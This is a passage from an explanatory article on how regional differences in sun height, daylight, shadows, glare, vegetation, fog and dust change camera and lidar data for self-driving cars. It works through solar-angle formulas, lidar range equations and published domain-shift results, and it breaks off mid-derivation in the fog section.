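# How climate, sun angle, vegetation and buildings change what self-driving cars sense from one region to another

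## What changes in camera and lidar data between driving regions

Many self-driving cars use cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, to find the road and everything on it. Neural networks trained on recordings that people have labelled identify the road, cyclists and other objects in the sensor data. Those recordings come from particular streets, often in a handful of cities, so the networks receive different data when the car drives elsewhere. A system's source region is the place where it was trained or passed its tests, and its target region is the place where it will drive next.

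Take a two-lane street at noon in January, with parked cars, a row of trees, an office block and a few people walking. Put it first in Singapore, then in Boston. The pair is convenient because Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, drove two small electric cars with an identical sensor layout through both cities, so differences in hardware don't muddy the comparison. (The snow below is imagined: nuScenes has sun, rain and cloud. Its companion image set, nuImages, does include snow, as *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes.)

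Nearly everything in the camera image changes between Singapore and Boston in winter. The noon sun stands about 68° above the horizon in Singapore and about 27° in Boston, so a ten-metre lamp post casts a four-metre shadow in Singapore and a twenty-metre one across the road in Boston. Boston's trees are bare and brown instead of dense and green, its pedestrians wear coats, and snow whitens the verge and may hide the lane markings.

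Lidar points change less than camera images, and in different parts of the scene. Roads and office blocks still appear as flat surfaces, and the twenty-metre shadow does not change the points. A bare tree returns points from its trunk and branches instead of a full crown, and some beams pass through to the wall behind. A snowbank adds a lump where the verge was flat. Falling snow adds stray points close to the car. Linnhoff, Hofrichter and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Conditions on Automotive Lidar Sensors*, found 95% of these points between 0.5 and 11 metres from one of the lidars they tested.

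Some of the differences are ones nobody would list from an armchair. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, had a vision-language model (one that describes pictures in words) compare cropped images of pedestrians from one district of each city. Singapore had more T-shirts, as one would expect from yearly mean temperatures of 27.8 °C and 11.0 °C. But five of the eight top-ranked differences came down to building work, such as people in work vests or in construction zones. And the differences were faint. Some scored about 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 means that the description separates the two cities no better than a coin toss. A pedestrian in Singapore mostly looks like a pedestrian in Boston; what shifts is how often the less common sorts turn up. (Building sites also come and go, so this particular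 difference may say more about the year of recording than about Singapore.)

### Reflected daylight and a private lamp

By day, a camera depends on the sun. Sunlight falls on a surface, the surface reflects part of it, and each pixel registers how much red, green and blue light arrives through the lens. For a matt surface in direct sun, the brightness follows

brightness ∝ E × ρ × cos θ

where E is the strength of the sunlight, ρ the share of it that the surface reflects, and θ the angle between the sun and a line standing straight out from the surface. A new region can change all three.

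The sun's angle also changes which surfaces are brightest. At noon in mid-January, a south-facing wall gets about 40% as much direct sunlight as the road in front of it in Singapore, but about twice as much as the road in Boston. The cameras on the nuScenes cars set their exposure automatically, which compensates for an image that is too dark overall, but no exposure setting can change which surface is brighter. This matters because cameras contribute colour and texture to the recognition of lane markings, signs and pedestrians (Viktor and Kiss, 2026, *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*).

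A lidar brings its own lamp. It fires an infrared laser pulse lasting a few nanoseconds, typically at a wavelength of 905 or 1550 nanometres, and times the echo. The distance is

R = c × τ / 2

where c is the speed of light and τ the time for the round trip. An echo after 400 nanoseconds puts the object at 60 metres. The nuScenes lidar does this with 32 beams that sweep a full circle twenty times a second, for up to 1.4 million points per second, each accurate to about two centimetres. Along with its position, each point carries an intensity, the strength of the returning pulse, as *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes.

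How strong is that pulse? *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions* gives the standard equation:

P(R) = P₀ × ρ × A₀ / (πR²) × μ₀ × exp(−2γR)

P₀ is the power of the outgoing pulse, A₀ is the area of the receiver's opening, and μ₀ is the share of light that its optics let through. All three are properties of the device. The region affects ρ, the target's reflectivity at the laser's wavelength (which need not match its visible colour), and γ, the rate at which the air weakens the beam. The equation doesn't include sunlight. The measured distance depends on when the echo arrives, and the echo only has to be strong enough to register.

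Sunlight enters a lidar as noise. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) calculates this background from the product of sunlight, reflectivity and angle, which also forms the camera's picture. The lidar must pick out its echo from this background, but in practice the noise seems to have little effect on the distances it measures. Linnhoff and colleagues left three lidars on a German airfield for six months and found no difference in echo strength between bright and dull surroundings. Two of the three reported phantom points, but only when the sun shone straight into the sensors. *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* describes a harsher test, in which a lamp as bright as the summer sun in the Nevada desert shone from directly in front of the sensor. The average intensity fell by 47%, but the number of points on the target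 fell by less than 2%, which left its shape nearly intact.

### Three kinds of shift

Climate is only one of the reasons why data differ between regions, so it helps to give the reasons separate names.

An **appearance shift** is a change in how the same kinds of things look to a sensor, caused by light, weather, season, plants or surface materials. Examples include Boston's long January shadows and snow over a kerb.

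A **geometric shift** is a change in the size, shape or arrangement of objects and roads. *3DLabelProp* (Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2025) shows two vehicles labelled "truck", one from a German dataset and one from an American dataset, with very different bodies. Roads vary too. *NuPlan* (2021), which describes a dataset for testing driving decisions, mentions Las Vegas intersections with up to eight parallel lanes in each direction.

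A **behavioural shift** is a change in how road users move and respond to one another. *NuPlan* reports that drivers in Boston often double-park and that Pittsburgh has its own custom about who goes first when someone turns left.

Some regional differences fit more than one category. A palm differs from a maple in both colour and shape, since a palm is a pole with a tuft on top and a maple has a spreading crown. Plants count as appearance here because they vary with the climate, though lidar registers the difference almost purely as shape. Driving on the left involves both geometry and behaviour, because the lanes are mirrored and people drive accordingly. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes removing the mirroring by flipping recorded Singapore traffic and its map so that everyone keeps to the right, which leaves the drivers' other habits unchanged.

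Lidar research has its own terms, which overlap with the ones used here and can be confused with them. In *Domain generalization of 3D semantic segmentation in autonomous driving*, Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette (2022) divide the differences between lidar datasets into three types. Sensor shift comes from the device's technology, resolution and position on the car. Appearance shift comes from similar objects looking different, because of vegetation, season and fog, but also the size of cars. Scene shift comes from different objects being present, such as traffic lights, which are typical of cities but not highways. Their 2025 paper widens scene shift to include behaviour, such as pedestrians walking all over a university campus but keeping to the sidewalks in a suburb.

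| Change between two datasets | Kind of shift here | Category in Sanchez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trees lose their leaves | appearance | appearance |
| Fog adds stray points | appearance | appearance |
| Cars are larger | geometric | appearance |
| Traffic lights appear | geometric | scene |
| Pedestrians leave the sidewalk | behavioural | scene (2025 version) |
| A 32-beam lidar replaces a 64-beam one | none: a change of equipment | sensor |

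The third row is easy to misread. Classing car size as appearance makes sense for lidar, which relies mostly on shape. But a reader who takes "appearance shift" in a lidar paper to mean sun and snow will blame the climate for losses that bigger cars caused.

### Putting a number on the loss

*Deep Transfer Learning for Intelligent Vehicle Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) groups the networks' work into two main tasks. Detection finds each object and draws a box around it. Segmentation labels every pixel or lidar point, including those in the background.

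The usual score for segmentation is **mIoU**, mean intersection over union. Suppose a network labels 100 points as car, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 20 points that belong to cars. The intersection is 80 and the union is 120, so the score for cars is 67%. The mIoU is the average of these scores over all classes, with bicycles given as much weight as roads.

Detection is usually scored by **mAP**, mean average precision. A detector can report only high-confidence objects and miss many, or report every possible object and raise false alarms. Average precision summarises performance across that trade-off, and mAP averages the result over classes. Benchmarks differ in what they count as a correct detection, which affects how much a geometric shift appears to lower the score. Caesar and colleagues accept a detection if its centre lies close enough to the true centre on the ground, and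 average over four limits from half a metre to four metres. They chose this rule partly to keep size errors out of the score. The Waymo Open Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, instead requires a vehicle's predicted and true boxes to overlap by 70%. If a detector trained on small cars places a box of 4.2 by 1.8 metres exactly on the centre of a pickup of 5.8 by 2.0 metres, and the heights are equal, the overlap is 65%, so the detection counts under the first rule but not the second.

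A score also needs a comparison. Suppose a network trained only on Boston data gets an mIoU of 80 in Boston and 60 in Singapore. In Singapore it is a **source-only model**, meaning that it has learned only from source-region data. Its **relative drop** is 20/80, or 25%. Some of that drop may occur because the Singapore test is harder. To find out, researchers train the same network on labelled Singapore data and test this version, called the **oracle**, on the same Singapore images. If the oracle scores 75, then about 5 of the 20 lost points reflect a harder test, and the other 15 are the **domain gap**, which is the oracle's score minus the source-only model's score.

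Jaritz, Vu and colleagues (2021) measured such gaps separately for a camera network and a lidar network in *Cross-modal Learning for Domain Adaptation in 3D Semantic Segmentation*. In the test most relevant to sunlight, they trained both networks on daytime nuScenes data and tested them at night. They compared each network with an oracle trained on an even mix of day and night data, because night frames were scarce. The camera network scored 47.8 against its oracle's 61.5, and the lidar network scored 68.8 against 69.8. The paper reports these gaps as 13.6 and 1.1 points, which differ slightly from the scores above because of rounding. Triess, Dreissig and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Deep Domain Adaptation for LiDAR Perception*, set day-to-night change aside as not worth investigating for lidar, and the lidar network's small gap supports that decision.

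Lidar segmentation networks can lose much of their accuracy in a new city. In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) trained seven networks on nuScenes and tested them in Paris with the same model of lidar. The best network averaged 32.5 across object classes in Paris, against 73.5 on nuScenes, a relative drop of 56%. Without a network trained on Paris data for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the domain gap (the mismatch between training and test data) and how much from the Paris scenes being harder, since some recordings include rain and pedestrians under umbrellas. In Paris, the same network scored above 83 on both buildings and vegetation but below 1 on bicycles, traffic cones and trailers.

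Networks that use lidar intensity, the closest lidar equivalent of colour, can transfer poorly between regions. Sanchez and colleagues (2022) trained six networks on data from a German suburb, with and without intensity, and tested them on a Chinese campus. Removing intensity lowered all six networks' scores on the German data but raised their scores on the Chinese data, by 6 to 8.5 points for three networks and by one point or less for the others. However, the two datasets also used different lidars, and Sanchez and colleagues attribute the result to intensity values depending heavily on the sensor and even its firmware. The experiment therefore does not prove that Chinese surfaces reflect differently.

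An overall performance gap between two regions can't show whether changes in appearance matter as much as changes in geometry and behaviour. Jaritz and colleagues found a gap of 17.0 points for the camera and 13.3 for the lidar between the USA and Singapore, but those figures combine the effects of trees, truck bodies and mirrored road layouts. *xMUDA* (2019), the earlier paper that this work extends, leaves open which sensor a change of country affects more, since some classes may change more in shape and others more in appearance. Behaviour is even harder to measure on the same scale, because the software can segment a double-parked car perfectly and still wait behind it after its driver has left.

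## Calculating a region's sun angle and daylight, and what they do to sensors

Sunlight is the easiest to predict of the causes that contribute to a gap like the one between the USA and Singapore. The sun's position depends only on latitude, date and time of day, so anyone can calculate it for two cities and compare them before a car has driven in either.

The date enters as the declination δ, the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead at noon. It swings from −23.44° at the December solstice to +23.44° at the June solstice. For day n of the year, this approximation is good to about a degree:

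δ ≈ −23.44° × cos(360° × (n + 10) / 365)

Write φ for the latitude, counted as positive in the north. The solar elevation at noon is then

noon elevation = 90° − |φ − δ|

and the elevation h at any other time follows from

sin h = sin φ × sin δ + cos φ × cos δ × cos H

where H is 15° for every hour before or after noon. At sunrise and sunset h is zero, which gives the length of the day in hours:

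day length = (2 / 15) × arccos(−tan φ × tan δ)

(Inside the polar circles the term in brackets can fall outside the range from −1 to 1. The sun then stays up, or down, all day.)

In Boston, at 42.36° north, the difference between φ and δ on the December solstice is 65.8°, so the noon sun is 24.2° above the horizon. Three hours later, H is 45° and sin h is 0.21, so the sun is only 12° high. The arccos in the day-length formula is 66.7°, which gives 8.9 hours of daylight.

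| City and latitude | Solstice | Noon elevation | Day length | Time with the sun up but below 25° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 1.35° N | December | 65° | 11.9 h | 3.7 h |
| | June | 68° | 12.1 h | 3.6 h |
| Phoenix, 33.45° N | December | 33° | 9.8 h | 5.4 h |
| | June | 80° | 14.2 h | 4.3 h |
| Boston, 42.36° N | December | 24° | 8.9 h | 8.9 h |
| | June | 71° | 15.1 h | 4.9 h |
| Helsinki, 60.17° N | December | 6° | 5.5 h | 5.5 h |
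| | June | 53° | 18.5 h | 7.9 h |

Two rows are counterintuitive. Phoenix's June sun climbs higher than Singapore's at either solstice. Helsinki has more hours of low sun in June than in December because its summer sun takes so long to rise and set.

The formulas use solar time, in which noon is when the sun is highest (about 1 pm clock time in Singapore). They also leave out the sun's width and the bending of light in the air, which together add about 7 minutes of daylight to a December day in Singapore and 22 minutes in Helsinki.

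### Driving towards the sun

Low sun does the most harm when the car is heading towards it. In *A novel method for predicting and mapping the presence of sun glare*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2018) worked out where this happens in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They treat glare as possible when the sun is within 25° of the driving direction both horizontally and vertically. They measure the vertical angle from the slope of the road, so a car going uphill can face glare when the sun is higher in the sky.

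The last column of the table gives the time for which the vertical half of the rule holds on a level road. The horizontal half needs the sun's compass bearing A, counted clockwise from north:

cos A = (sin δ − sin φ × sin h) / (cos φ × cos h)

(In the afternoon, subtract the result from 360°.)

On the December solstice, Singapore's sun climbs so steeply that its bearing moves only from 113° to 117° while it is low in the morning. Glare therefore mostly affects cars heading roughly east-south-east in the morning and west-south-west in the evening. Boston's sun stays low all that day, and its bearing moves from 123° at sunrise to 237° at sunset. A car driving due south in Boston can therefore face glare for about 3.4 hours around noon, while one driving due south in Singapore faces none.

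Li and colleagues' hourly table for Cambridge shows the same pattern. On 20 December, glare is possible in some street directions at every full hour from 8 am to 3 pm, compared with only two morning hours and three evening hours on 20 June. At any one moment, though, the exposed headings span only 50°, about one-seventh of the compass.

Boston's 8.9 hours are sensitive to the choice of limit, because the noon sun stays less than one degree below 25°. With a limit of 20°, the December figures fall to 5.4 hours for Boston and 2.9 for Singapore. The 25° limit comes from research on human drivers, whereas a level camera with a 90° horizontal field of view and a 16:9 picture has the sun in its frame up to 45° to either side and 29° above the horizon.

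Trees, buildings and hills often hide a low sun, and Li and colleagues used Google Street View to account for this. They sampled the streets every 40 metres, used a segmentation network to separate sky from everything else in each panorama, and calculated which pixel the sun would occupy at a given hour. They counted glare only if that pixel showed sky. When they checked eight places on foot, the sun disappeared from view within three minutes of the predicted time.

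The correction visibly reduces the glare shown on their maps, but they don't say by how much. They couldn't map winter because only 400 of their sites had a panorama from the leaf-off months. Using summer panoramas instead would underestimate winter glare, because they show trees in full leaf where the December sun would shine through bare branches.

Buildings beside the road also help least when the sun is straight ahead. Suppose a row of 15-metre buildings stands 10 metres to one side of the car. If the sun is 25° to that side, the buildings hide it until it is about 32° high. If the sun is only 5° to the side, they hide it only until it is 7° high.

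### Saturation, flare and what software can undo

A camera pixel can register only so much light. Above that limit it saturates, and that part of the picture turns solid white. The camera's dynamic range is the span between that limit and the faintest light the pixel can distinguish from noise.

Low sun widens the range of brightness in the scene. At noon on the December solstice, a south-facing wall in Helsinki gets about nine times as much direct sunlight per square metre as the road in front of it. A camera can usually handle that difference, but it works much less well when the sun itself is in the same frame as a pedestrian in the shade.

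Glare also affects pixels beyond the saturated ones. Light from a single point would ideally land on one pixel, but it scatters and reflects inside the lens and camera body and reaches others too (Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani, 2024, *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*). This causes lens flare, which appears as halos, ghost images and a pale veil that lowers contrast. Flare tends to be worse in cameras on self-driving cars than in expensive photographic ones, because limits on cost and size favour simple lenses without anti-glare coatings.

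For a given camera and lens, this smearing is fairly predictable. Alam and colleagues write it as

Y = G ∗ X + n

where X is the picture a perfect lens would deliver, Y is the recorded picture and n is noise. G, the glare spread function, describes how light from one point spreads over the sensor, and the asterisk applies that spread to every point in the picture.

Their software tries to reverse the smear by running the equation backwards. Before this step, they measure G by photographing a small lit hole in a dark surround at many exposures. They then estimate the true brightness of the saturated pixels from the darkest parts of the picture, which should be nearly black, so most of the light there must be stray.

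On images from a real autonomous car, the method beat the best competing one by 5.15% in object detection, 18.16% in object recognition and 1.03% in lane detection. These margins don't measure how much of the lost performance the method recovered. A small comparison of selected images before and after processing is more helpful. The detector found 15 objects before and 17 after, and the number of detected lane points rose from 316 to 388.

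Some of the alternatives made the results worse. After a filter sharpened local contrast, the system detected 13 objects and only 12 lane points. More importantly, the road images were all night scenes and the other test scene was a tunnel built in a laboratory, so we can only guess whether the method helps as much against a low sun, such as Boston's in December.

Another option is to give less weight to measurements that glare has made unreliable. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) does this for a depth sensor that maps free space. Under severe glare, standard processing filled the map with phantom obstacles, and only 28.6% of runs succeeded. The new method raised that to 91.4% and cut emergency stops from 6.84 to 0.85 per ten metres. Stops that frequent suggest a slow robot rather than a car, so although the method may work on roads, the numbers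 won't carry over.

### Shadows, colour and wet roads

An object's shadow is as long as its height divided by tan h. At noon on the December solstice, the shadow of a one-metre roadside railing reaches about half a metre in Singapore, 2.2 metres in Boston and nine metres in Helsinki. If the road runs east to west with the railing on its south side, the Singapore shadow stays near the kerb, the Boston one falls into the first lane and the Helsinki one crosses both. (Singapore's noon shadows also switch sides over the year. They point north in December and south in June.)

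Thin shadows and the bright strips between them can look like lane markings. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean simulated images, then compared the detectors' scores on the same test scenes with and without added shadows of street lights, fences, railings and wires.

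Shadows lowered accuracy, the share of lane points placed within 20 pixels of the truth, by 7.2 points on average. Reflections lowered it by 6.9 points, and road damage such as cracks and tyre marks by 2.6. On a second score, which counts missed and false lanes, reflections were slightly worse than shadows, with a drop of 13.4 points against 12.8. Averaged over all the illusions, accuracy fell by 2.5 points at the mildest severity level and 19.1 at the harshest.

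A lane detector trained only on the simulated images scored between 5 and 7 points lower on three real-world datasets than one trained on the real images. The gap is noticeable, but a detector that had learned nothing useful about real lanes from the simulator would have done far worse. Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language driving models, which answer questions about the scene, and shadows lowered their answer scores by only 0.6 points. This small drop doesn't prove that the newer models see lanes better, because answer scores and lane-detection scores measure such different things.

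Reflections depend on sun height even more than shadows do. A dry road scatters sunlight in all directions, while a film of water acts partly as a mirror. By the standard optics of water, the film reflects about 2% of the light when the sun is 65° high, 9% at 24° and 50% at 6°. Direction adds to the difference, because light reflected from a high sun goes steeply upwards and misses a forward-facing camera, while light from a low sun runs almost level into the lens and covers the lane markings in glare. The reflection score from Zhang and colleagues can't be attributed to the sun alone, since it also includes street lamps at night and reflections from other vehicles.

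The colour of daylight also changes with the sun's height. Air scatters blue light more than red, and light from a lower sun passes through more air. At noon in December, sunlight crosses about 1.1 times the vertical thickness of the atmosphere in Singapore, 2.4 times in Boston and more than eight times in Helsinki. Direct sunlight in Helsinki is therefore yellower, while shadows, lit by the sky, stay bluish. Cameras compensate by white balancing, which scales red, green and blue so that white objects look white, but one setting for the whole picture cannot be right for both the sunlit and shaded halves of a road.

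### Sunlight in a lidar detector

Sunlight adds noise to a lidar's signal. *Simulation-Driven Approach for Occlusion-Based Non-Line-Of-Sight Detection Using a Low-Cost Flash LiDAR* (2026) models these background photons (particles of light) as arriving at random times spread evenly over the measurement period, and the lidar's echo as arriving in one burst.

Background light can trigger a lidar's detector many times before the laser pulse returns. *Histogram-less LiDAR through SPAD response linearization* (2023) reports about 133 million triggers a second under background light equivalent to about 85 kilolux, not far below the 100 kilolux at which the industry usually tests. At that rate, the detector triggers about 13 times in the 100 nanoseconds light takes to reach an object 15 metres away and return.

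Background light does harm mainly because it fluctuates, since the electronics could subtract a steady background. If N photons arrive on average, the actual count typically varies by about √N. To avoid false alarms, Guo sets the detection threshold at five times the size of the fluctuation. Stronger sunlight therefore raises the threshold, and faint echoes from distant objects no longer reach it.

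The loss of range follows in two steps. The fluctuation grows with the square root of the sunlight E on the target, while the echo weakens with the square of the distance. (The sunlight reaching the detector doesn't weaken with distance in the same way, because the detector takes in a larger patch of a farther surface.) At the maximum range the echo only just reaches the threshold, so

1 / R² ∝ √E, and therefore R ∝ 1 / E^(1/4)

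Lidar's maximum range varies inversely with the fourth root of sunlight, so twice as much sunlight shortens it by only 16%. Ignoring losses in the air, a level road at December noon gets 2.2 times as much direct sunlight in Singapore as in Boston, which makes the maximum range to the road surface about 18% shorter in Singapore. For a south-facing wall, the ratio is reversed and the range is shorter in Boston. Neither loss matters for a car 30 metres ahead with a strong echo, which fits what Linnhoff and colleagues found on their German airfield.

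Designers can further reduce the effect of background light. *A trillion frames per second* (2018) reports that sunlight is nearly ten times weaker at a wavelength of 1500 nanometres than at 800. By the fourth-root rule, this would increase the range by a factor of about 1.8 if nothing else changed. The sensor in *A 320x240 SPAD dToF Flash LiDAR sensor combining TDC and multi-time-gating* (2026) can lower its resolution to reduce noise. At a quarter of its full resolution, it produced a less noisy depth image under 130 kilolux than at full resolution under 100. According to Guo, background light does not affect lidars that measure the frequency of a continuous beam instead of timing pulses.

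### How much driving happens in the dark

Night affects cameras far more than lidars, as the day-to-night test by Jaritz and colleagues showed, so any comparison of two regions should include the share of driving done at night. The day-length formula provides most of what is needed to calculate that share. Suppose a taxi service runs from 6 am to 10 pm solar time with steady demand. On the December solstice, the sun is below the horizon for 25% of its driving in Singapore, 39% in Phoenix, 44% in Boston and 66% in Helsinki. On the June solstice, the shares are 25%, 18%, 15% and 5%.

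Over a year, the sun is up for about half of all hours at every latitude. A service that runs around the clock with constant demand would therefore do about half its driving in the dark anywhere, and latitude would affect only how much of that falls in winter. The 6-to-10 service gets less daylight over the year in the north because much of Helsinki's summer daylight comes before its first trip. An estimate for a real fleet would use hourly trip counts instead of steady demand, use clock time, and treat twilight separately.

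### Detection tests with a low sun

The most systematic recent test of sun height comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) used the CARLA simulator to drive a car towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. Five object detectors, all trained on a general collection of photographs, each produced a confidence score for detecting the sign. Passing the test required an average confidence of at least 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, which is the car's stopping distance on dry asphalt.

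The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, from a clear view to a heavily hidden sign. Among the weather settings, fog and sun height had the largest effects. Taken at face value, this suggests that the lower sun could cause problems for any fleet moving north.

But the experiment tested sun heights of 57°, 23° and −10°, and the problems appeared at −10°, when the sun is below the horizon, so "low sun" here mostly means night. The main finding isn't based on the comparison between 57° and 23°, which is the one relevant to Singapore and Boston at noon in December.

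A second set of 1,056 scenarios used extreme weather and included a run described as severe sun glare. That run also had the sun at −10°, below the horizon, where it could not shine into a camera, and it used a stop sign with altered colour, contrast and texture. Average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40, the same as in a run with the altered sign in clear weather and the sun at 75°. In a third run with the altered sign, with dense fog and the sun at 10°, it was 0.02. Three single runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that the fog lowered confidence, not the sun.

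Vassilev and colleagues also drove a real car towards a stop sign partly blocked by a person. The detector's confidence in the sign dropped sharply in one run and rose too late in the other, similar to the simulator results. They didn't vary sun or fog in these drives, so they tested only the effect of obstruction in the real world. They acknowledge that CARLA's images are not photorealistic, that its weather is simplified and that a stop sign is only one kind of object.

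Real glare had its own dataset before this. Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022), in *GLARE*, collected 2,157 images of traffic signs in sun glare around Orlando, Florida. The material was scarce: about 40 hours of dashcam video contained 18 minutes with both glare and a usable sign. Seven detectors trained on an older American sign dataset without glare averaged an mAP of 19.4 on the glare images. Training on glare images instead raised the average to 39.6, and training on both raised it to 45.3. (The last figure is the mean of the seven published scores; the paper's text gives 42.3.)

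Gray and colleagues compared training sets, not the same signs with and without glare, so the 20-point difference doesn't measure the effect of glare. We can't tell how detectors trained on the older set would have done on clear images from the same dashcams. Detectors trained on the new images also had the advantage of familiar cameras and, for some kinds of sign, of frames from the same video as the test. The experiment does show that adding local glare images to the training data is worthwhile.

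### Tropical against temperate light

Vassilev et al. and Zhang et al. change the light in a simulator without matching it to two latitudes, and Gray et al. recorded in a single area, so none of these studies directly compares tropical with temperate light. The cleanest test would record the same streets and objects under Singapore's sun and then under Boston's.

Zhang and colleagues' results, combined with the solar table, give a rough estimate of how a lane detector's score would differ between Singapore and Boston. The estimate assumes that in every daylight frame with the sun below 25°, the score drops by the 7.2 points they measured for shadows, and that it doesn't drop in other daylight frames. On the December solstice, the sun is below 25° for 31% of Singapore's daylight and 100% of Boston's, so the detector would average about 5 points less in Boston. On the June solstice, the shares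 are 30% and 32%, and the difference shrinks to about a tenth of a point.

The 5-point loss is probably too high an estimate, since most low-sun frames have no fence shadow across the lane, although harsh shadows cause a larger loss than average. The contrast between the seasons is more reliable because it comes from the geometry and would hold under a different estimate of the loss. A system from Singapore would encounter fairly similar sun heights in Boston in June and quite different ones in December.

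## Estimating the effect of fog, haze and dust

Airports have recorded visibility every hour for decades, and these free records can be used to estimate fog, which can't be calculated from latitude and date. The records cover fog (water droplets that cut visibility below one kilometre), haze (finer particles that dim the view less) and blowing dust. In all three, the measure that matters for a sensor is the meteorological optical range (MOR), the distance over which the air reduces a light beam to 5% of its strength. Daytime airport visibility is close to the MOR. At night, airports report how far away a lamp would be visible, which is farther than the MOR in the same fog.

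### Counting fog hours

The Iowa Environmental Mesonet, an archive of weather observations, lets anyone download these reports. Stevens (2019), in *Trends in Instrument Flight Rules (IFR) Conditions at Major Airports*, used it to count hours of low cloud or poor visibility at the 30 busiest US airports. With a stricter limit, much the same procedure works for fog:

1. Download about ten recent years of reports for the airport. Older ones exaggerate today's fog, because hours of poor visibility have roughly halved since the mid-1970s.
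2. Keep only the last report of each hour. Airports issue extra reports in bad weather, so counting them all would inflate the fog.
3. Count the hours with the weather code FG (fog), and divide by the number of hours with a valid visibility reading.
4. Sort the same readings into bands, such as below 5 km, 1 km and 400 metres, to get the visibility distribution.

Archives use different visibility thresholds. Aviation records treat visibility as obstructed below seven miles, while ships report fog only below one kilometre (Filonczuk, Cayan and Riddle, 1995, *Variability of Marine Fog Along the California Coast*).

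METAR Central's *San Francisco International Airport*, an unofficial summary of such reports, gives a first idea of the result. Between September 2025 and July 2026, 0.4% of 7,804 reports mentioned fog, and 0.5% gave a visibility below three miles. Over a full year, 0.4% would be about 35 hours. (August is missing, and one year may be unusual.)

That seems low for a city famous for its fog. Stevens counted nearly 1,500 hours a year at the same airport in the 1970s and fewer than 500 recently, but those figures include every hour with cloud below 2,500 feet, which doesn't affect a car. *Local Climatological Data*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, describes a range of hills that holds back much of the sea fog. In summer the ocean side of the city gets an estimated 25 to 35% of the possible sunshine, and the sunniest part gets 70 to 80%. The airport lies on the bay, so its count is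 probably too low for streets near the ocean. The downtown weather station's summary shows an average of 0.0 days of heavy fog, most likely because nobody measures visibility there, so it can't be used to correct the airport's count.

Western Regional Climate Center's *Average Number of Days with Heavy Fog* gives the average number of days a year on which visibility fell to a quarter of a mile (400 metres) or less at some point. San Francisco's airport has 14, Fresno, in California's Central Valley, has 39, and Phoenix has one. In both Californian cities, nearly all of these days fall between November and February. According to Null's *Climate of San Francisco* (1995), the city's winter fog is rarer than its summer fog but typically much denser, and it drifts in mainly from the Central Valley.

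A severe but brief loss barely changes a yearly average. If fog halved a detector's score during San Francisco's 35 hours, the average would fall by only 0.2%. But a fleet in Fresno would meet dense fog on about two days out of five in December and January, and the National Weather Service's *Fresno Fog Facts* records 16 such days in a row in December 1985. Monthly counts are therefore more useful than annual ones.

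Airport reports are also coarse in the conditions where sensors struggle most. One fog report from San Francisco, reproduced in RotatePilot's *San Francisco Intl, US*, gives the visibility only as less than a quarter of a mile. It also gives a runway visual range, an estimate of how far a pilot can see along the runway, of 800 to 1,000 feet (about 240 to 300 metres). The runway visual range is worth extracting because it distinguishes 300-metre fog from 100-metre fog.

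### Dust storms in Phoenix

The fog table lists only one day of heavy fog for Phoenix, but it leaves out dust, which is also a hazard there. The city's most intense dust storms are haboobs, walls of dust that thunderstorm outflow pushes ahead of it.

Eagar, Herckes and Hartnett (2017), in *The characterization of haboobs and the deposition of dust in Tempe, AZ*, searched for haboobs in hourly weather reports from the Phoenix airport for 2005 to 2014 and airborne particle readings from nearby stations. They flagged hours with visibility below 16 km, strong wind, high particle levels or a weather code that could indicate dust, and grouped these hours into 422 events. Removing smog, fog, heavy rain and dust-free thunderstorms left 266. Of those, 96 had visibility of 11.3 km or less and the sudden rise in humidity and air pressure and drop in temperature typical of thunderstorm outflow.

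The yearly count ranged from 3 to 20. Insurance Journal's *What to Know About Massive Dust Storms Called Haboobs in Southwest* (2025) gives NOAA's figure of one to three large dust storms a year. The two figures are compatible because the higher count includes storms that reduce visibility only to 11.3 km, and air that clear leaves an object 50 metres away with 99% of its contrast. A haboob lasts one to four hours in any one place, so 96 haboobs in ten years means 10 to 38 hours a year, and perhaps only a few of those hours would impair a sensor.

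In those few hours, visibility can fall to a quarter of a mile, as it did across the city during a storm in August 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025). Two storms within three days in August 2026 cut it to half a mile, according to Newsday. Storms this short can peak between hourly reports, so the Mesonet's one-minute data are the better source for them. Lader, Raman and colleagues (2016) found in *Blowing Dust and Dust Storms* that 36% of Arizona's recorded dust events happened between 4 and 6 pm, although their data include road accident reports, which are more common at busy times.

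### How fog fades a picture

Suppose light travels from a parked car through fog to a camera. Every short stretch of fog removes the same fraction of the light that is left. If that fraction is β per metre, the share that survives a distance d is

t = exp(−βd)

Fog also adds light, because droplets all along the path scatter daylight into the lens. Call the brightness of endlessly thick fog A. A thin slice of fog at distance x, with thickness dx, contributes βA × exp(−βx) dx, since its light must also get through the fog in front of it. Summing the slices from the lens to the car gives A × (1 − exp(−βd)). The brightness that the camera records is therefore

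I = J × t + A × (1 − t)

where J is the brightness in clear air. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use this equation to paint fog into photographs.

The added light is the same for two neighbouring patches at the same distance, so subtracting one patch's brightness from the other's cancels it. This leaves their original difference in brightness multiplied by t, so t is also the share of contrast that remains.

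By definition, t is 0.05 when d equals the MOR. Solving for β gives
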